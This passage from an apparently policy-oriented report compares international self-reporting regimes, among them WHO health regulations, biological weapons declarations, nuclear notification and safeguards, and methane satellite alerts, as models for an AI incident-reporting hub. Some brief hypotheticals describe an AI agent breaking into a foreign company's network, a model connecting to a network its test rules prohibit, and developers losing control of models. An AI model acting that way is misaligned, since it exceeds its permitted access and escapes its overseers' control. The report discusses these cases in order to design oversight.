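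Publication would only partly solve this. Suppose the exercise had produced 30 warnings, each about a risk with a 5% chance of occurring. One or two of those risks should occur, but there is a 19% chance that three or more would, even if every estimate was correct. Decades of warnings might not be enough to distinguish good judgement from luck. An AI hub could make this easier by adding forecasts of more common events, giving an outside auditor a copy of every forecast on the day it is made, and publishing them all two years later.

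## Judging the design by other regimes that rely on self-reports

The IMF and FSB keep their warnings secret, so outsiders can't judge how well their exercise works. Five other international regimes have public track records. They cover disease outbreaks, biological weapons, nuclear accidents, nuclear materials and methane leaks, and all rely at some point on governments or companies reporting on themselves. For each, it helps to ask who is supposed to report, what share do, how quickly they do it, how anyone checks the reports, and what happens to those who stay silent or lie. Aviation reporting, influenza samples, drug safety and the EU's rules for banks have already supplied parts of a design for AI, but these five regimes are better evidence of how a whole system performs when a government would rather keep quiet.

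### The International Health Regulations

The closest model for an AI hub is probably the International Health Regulations, which oblige governments to warn the WHO about dangerous outbreaks although the WHO cannot enter a country without permission. They bind 196 countries, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*. Under the current text from the WHO, a warning goes through four steps:

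1. A national authority assesses the event. Four diseases always require notification: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, any new subtype of human influenza, and SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome). For other events, the authority asks whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the WHO.
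2. The authority has 24 hours after the assessment to send the notification. It then keeps the WHO informed of laboratory results, cases and deaths.
3. The WHO also collects unofficial reports, for example from the news. If one suggests a possible international emergency, the WHO must ask the government concerned to verify it. The government has 24 hours to acknowledge the request and provide the information it has.
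4. The WHO offers to help assess the danger. If the government refuses and the risk is large enough, the WHO should tell other governments what it knows.

Governments must also report signs of a danger abroad, such as an infected traveller or contaminated goods, within 24 hours where practicable. If a country hides an outbreak, its neighbours may therefore report it.

The regulations impose no fines, but they give governments a reason to report an outbreak before others discover it. The WHO generally can't share an official notification with all other governments until it has grounds to do so, such as having declared an emergency or confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally. This restriction doesn't apply to what the WHO learns from unofficial sources, so a government that waits for journalists to find the outbreak loses some control over the information. However, the restriction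 may delay warnings to other countries.

The latest amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 and apply to 182 of the 196 countries. The United States and a few others formally rejected them and remain under the older rules. According to the South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, they rejected the amendments mainly to assert their sovereignty over health security.

The amendments make modest changes to reporting. Under WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), the WHO "may" share information when a government refuses help in a serious case. The marked-up text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) changes this to "should", and makes the same change for governments consulting the WHO about events they don't yet understand. The amendments also add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and require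 each country to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. The 24-hour deadlines are unchanged, and the WHO still can't inspect or punish anyone.

### SARS, Ebola and COVID-19

Three outbreaks show where the delays occur. The SARS outbreak came before the 2005 rules and led to them.

| Outbreak | First known case | Government informs the WHO | WHO raises the alarm | Delay before the government's report | Delay after it |
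|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | November 2002, China | 11 February 2003 | 12 March 2003 | About 3 months | 1 month |
| Ebola | December 2013, Guinea | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | About 3 months | 4½ months |
| COVID-19 | December 2019, China | 3 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 | About 1 month | 1 month |

When SARS appeared, the old International Health Regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. China had no legal duty to report a new kind of pneumonia, and although rumours reached the WHO, it had no right to an answer from China. The 2005 revision fixed both problems by covering any dangerous event and requiring states to answer the WHO's requests for verification.

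In the Ebola outbreak, the duty to notify mattered less than detection beforehand and the WHO's response afterwards. Local clinics in Guinea didn't recognise the disease for about three months, so the government couldn't report it. The WHO then took more than four months to declare an emergency, by which time the virus had reached several other countries. More than 11,000 people died. Later reviews concluded that governments could not be trusted to grade their own ability to detect outbreaks. Since 2016 the WHO has offered evaluations by outside experts, but countries can decline them.

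**COVID-19** tested the WHO's use of unofficial reports. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a public notice from Wuhan health officials about pneumonia cases. The WHO asked China for verification on 1 January and received information on 3 January, about a day late. Without the notice, the first official report might have taken longer. But China's answer was incomplete. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January, but outsiders did not obtain the sequence until 11 January, and Chinese officials did not confirm that the disease was spreading between people until 20 January.

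The delay before the first official report was much shorter for COVID-19 than for SARS, in the same country. The new rules probably helped, but so did better laboratories and wider internet use, and three outbreaks are too few to separate these causes.

### Declarations that nobody checks

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It has 189 member states but no organisation to implement it, only a support unit with four staff, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). Since 1987 its members have exchanged annual declarations about their high-security laboratories, defensive research, unusual outbreaks, vaccine factories, laws and past weapons programmes.

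Participation is growing. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 declarations in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, still only about 60% of members. By 12 September, 108 declarations had arrived for 2025. Only 67 states met the 15 April deadline, and 35 have never submitted a declaration, according to a briefing by the support unit in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025).

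Much of this silence is probably not deliberate. Many officials responsible have no legal power to obtain information from other parts of their government. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025) reports that Bhutan told the other members the main obstacle was a lack of resources, not of political will. Training seems to help. The support unit has held 55 training events since 2022, and the number of states that have never reported has fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35.

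The bigger problem is that few people use the declarations. In 2025, 65% of them were available only to other member states. When the support unit surveyed about 60 national officials, 59% said they rarely or never looked at other countries' declarations, and 7% said they did so regularly. Shearer, Potter and colleagues argue in *BWC confidence-building measures* that low participation, doubts about accuracy, restricted access and a lack of analysis limit the system's value.

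The declarations also can't expose a lie. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange from 1987 while running a vast secret weapons programme, which Russia admitted in 1992. The support unit's head told members that the declarations are no substitute for verification and were never designed to assess compliance. A state that suspects a violation can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the five permanent members can veto the request. States that don't submit a declaration face no penalty, and members still disagree about whether they have to submit one.

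Attempts to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have been slow. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in the 1990s and stopped in 2001, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Members now agree that a new group should discuss verification after their 2027 conference. By August 2026 they had agreed on 93.5% of the text of a wider reform package, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The last negotiating session is due to begin on 7 December, but the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block agreement. At their annual meeting in December 2025, members could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

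### Chernobyl, and what inspectors missed in Iraq

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after detectors at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 km away had picked up the fallout. Five months later, governments opened the **Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident** for signature. It requires a country to immediately notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the countries that may be affected of any accident that could send a dangerous amount of radiation across a border. The notice must include the time, place and nature of the accident.

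The convention does not provide for inspectors or fines. These are hardly necessary for a large accident, because radiation detectors in neighbouring countries make discovery almost certain (*d* is close to 100% in the earlier calculation of when reporting is worthwhile).

Smaller accidents, however, can go unreported even when other countries detect them. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals in Russia, but Russia denied responsibility, and no country has reported the accident. The amounts in Europe were harmless, so the country responsible could argue that the convention didn't apply. The evidence showed that an accident had happened and roughly where, but nobody had to explain what went wrong.

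The IAEA's safeguards are instead meant to stop countries from diverting nuclear material to weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty declare their nuclear material and facilities. IAEA inspectors then count and weigh the material, take samples, and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. If a country breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006.

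Iraq was a member of the treaty, and inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material in the 1980s without finding any diversion. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, the research centre the inspectors had been visiting. The agency had the legal power to request special inspections outside the declared locations, but it had little information about where to look, and in practice it checked only what Iraq had declared.

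Countries that accept the IAEA's 1997 Additional Protocol make much broader declarations and give inspectors access to more places at short notice. Inspectors can wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of enriched uranium. The agency also compares the declarations with satellite images, trade data and other outside information. About 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary.

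Iraq's case matters for AI because outside assessors are now in a similar position. An assessor who carefully examines three models a developer has listed learns nothing about a fourth the developer has left out.

### Satellites that see methane leaks

Methane causes about a third of current global warming, and a few very large leaks from oil and gas sites, coal mines and landfills contribute much of it. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the Methane Alert and Response System, which uses satellites to find these leaks without anyone's permission. It then alerts the government and the company and asks them to investigate. The satellites solve the detection problem that an AI hub would struggle with.

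The system has sent more than 5,000 alerts to 33 countries, but only 13% receive a response, according to UNEP (2026). A response means that someone investigated the leak and sent information back, but the leak may not have been repaired. Down To Earth's *Plug the leaks* (2025) reports that the response rate rose from 1% to 12% in the year to October 2025, so it has barely improved since. *Big Oil's big methane is still a big problem*, by the campaign group Earthworks, cites a UNEP figure of 2% for the United States.

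UNEP has verified just over 40 cases in which someone reduced the emissions, fewer than one for every 100 alerts. That understates the success rate per leak, since one leak can trigger several alerts. Some repairs also had large effects. In Algeria, an alert led to the repair of a leak that had lasted for decades, with a near-term effect comparable to taking half a million cars off the road each year.

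Ten countries answer at least 80% of their alerts, so a high response rate is possible with the existing technology. The others may lack trained staff, a contact at the company or a reason to care. UNEP wants to raise the response rate to 80% by 2030 by training officials and working more closely with national oil companies. Unlike the health regulations, UNEP can't require anyone to reply.

### What carries over to AI

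The WHO's right to act on unofficial reports is the most useful feature to copy. An AI hub could send a news story, a victim's logs or a researcher's findings to a developer's government and expect a reply within 24 hours. If no reply came and the danger was serious, the hub could warn other countries based on the information it had.

Such a rule might not have immediately exposed the source of the Hugging Face breach. If a hub had asked every large developer about the breach on the day Hugging Face announced it, OpenAI could have honestly answered the next day that it knew of no connection. Besides replying quickly, each developer should therefore state which systems it has searched and when it will finish searching the rest, and the hub should ask again on that date.

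Reports from other countries would help too. If an agent from a US developer breaks into a Kenyan company's network, Kenya may notice first. A duty to report harm from foreign AI systems would give the hub a second source that the developer and its government don't control.

A short always-notify list would save time, but its entries have to be easy to recognise. A laboratory test can identify smallpox, but staff may argue for days about whether a developer has "lost control" of a model, because no test can establish it. It would be better to list events that staff can confirm from logs, such as a model connecting to a network that its test rules prohibited. The list would also need a few general questions like the WHO's, because the next serious incident may be of a new kind that isn't listed, as COVID-19 wasn't on the WHO's list.

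AI differs from these fields in four important ways.

**There are few frontier developers.** The Biological Weapons Convention's support unit has to remind dozens of governments to report, while a hub could contact every leading AI developer in a morning. The hub could realistically aim for complete participation, and it would know who was missing. But each missing developer would matter more. If nine of ten developers report and the tenth has a third of all users, a participation rate of 90% is misleading.

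**Most AI incidents leave no physical trace.** Fallout and methane drift to places where others can measure them. The nearest equivalent in AI is the record an agent leaves on someone else's computer, and an incident inside a developer's own systems may leave nothing outside them. For such cases, the hub's position would be closer to that of the Biological Weapons Convention than to UNEP's. Even better detection may not lead to a response, since seven out of eight alerts from the methane system go unanswered even when a satellite has photographed the leak.

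**Private companies hold the evidence.** A treaty that binds only governments would achieve little if officials had no legal power to question developers. Many officials face the same difficulty with the biological weapons forms. Each member would therefore need a national law giving officials this power. The EU already has a law, with fines for developers that don't comply, but none of the five international regimes can fine anyone.

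**AI changes faster than these regimes update their rules.** The forms for biological weapons declarations have had no major revision since 1991, and the latest amendments to the International Health Regulations, adopted in June 2024, took more than 15 months to take effect. Developers release new AI models every few months. A hub's founding agreement should therefore contain only the basic duties and let a technical committee update the list of reportable events, perhaps twice a year.

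An opt-out rule for approving changes would suit an AI hub better than a consensus rule, but it wouldn't guarantee the participation of the countries that matter most. Amendments to the health regulations bind every country that doesn't reject them by a deadline, which is how they came to cover 182 countries. Under the consensus rule of the Biological Weapons Convention, a single objection could have stopped them. However, the United States, home to several leading AI developers, opted out of the health amendments.

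Finally, as the Iraqi case suggests, the hub should ask each developer for an inventory of all its advanced models, including those that only its staff use, before it asks about incidents. The hub would compare the inventory with job advertisements, research papers, whistleblowers' reports and whatever cloud providers are willing to disclose. This would catch some omissions, though AI has no equivalent of the swab tests that nuclear inspectors use to detect traces of uranium.

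### Is it worth building a hub before a crisis?

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding agreements on AI nearly impossible until a crisis makes doing nothing more damaging. They say that before then, governments should draft treaties, give AI safety institutes emergency powers and set up channels for sharing information with companies. Their argument depends on the claim that a crisis gives existing institutions more power but rarely produces good new ones.

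The main example in the Chatham House study is the financial crisis of 2008. Central banks and finance ministries already had staff, data and legal powers, so they could act together within weeks. In 2017, the WannaCry malware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Chatham House attributes the lack of international reform afterwards to no institution having jurisdiction or a plan. Chernobyl also fits the argument, because the IAEA had existed since 1957 and governments could negotiate the notification convention there.

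COVID-19 is the obvious counterexample. The WHO was more than 70 years old, and its regulations had been in force for over 12 years, but governments mostly acted independently. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to the WHO's existing weakness, public distrust of experts, and governments blaming one another. This may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, because institutions can always be called strong or weak depending on whether the response succeeded.

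The major economies may also have cooperated in 2008 because the crisis hit them all at once, giving them the same reason to do so. An AI disaster caused by one country's developer might look more like COVID-19, with governments disputing its origin and accusing each other. A hub that already held logs and dated reports from the developer could help settle the dispute, but it couldn't make rivals trust the answer.

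An institution built in advance may also prepare for the wrong danger. The old health regulations were designed for diseases such as cholera and did not cover SARS. This is a reason to start with what would be useful in almost any crisis, such as contacts who answer at night, a secure channel, and analysts who have practised together. Countries without leading AI developers should be members from the beginning. After the 2008 financial crisis, richer countries wrote most of the new financial rules, and poorer countries had little say even though the crisis had hurt them.

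On balance, there is a good case for building a small hub early, mainly because it would cost little and improvising appears to have worked worse in the past. The evidence that such a hub would make governments cooperate in an emergency is much weaker.

### The regimes compared

The last row adds the EU's rules for the most powerful AI models.

| Regime | Who reports | What share do so | How fast | How anyone checks | What follows silence or falsehood |
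|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | Governments | Unknown, because nobody can count hidden outbreaks | 24 hours after assessment, and 24 hours to answer the WHO | Unofficial reports, other countries' reports and requests for verification | The WHO can warn others; no fines |
| Biological weapons declarations | Governments | About 60% in 2024 | Once a year; about a third of members on time in 2025 | No official checks | No penalty for silence; the Security Council can investigate suspected violations |
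| Nuclear accident notification | The government responsible for the site | Unknown; no country reported the 2017 release | Immediately | Radiation detectors abroad | Embarrassment; no fines |
| IAEA safeguards | Governments | Nearly all treaty members that have significant nuclear activities | Regular accounts of nuclear material | Inspectors, cameras, seals and samples | Referral to the Security Council |
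| Methane alerts | Governments and companies, after an alert | 13% of alerts answered | No binding deadline | Satellites | No penalty, but the leak remains visible |
| EU rules for AI models | Developers | Unknown | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Information requests from the AI Office | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
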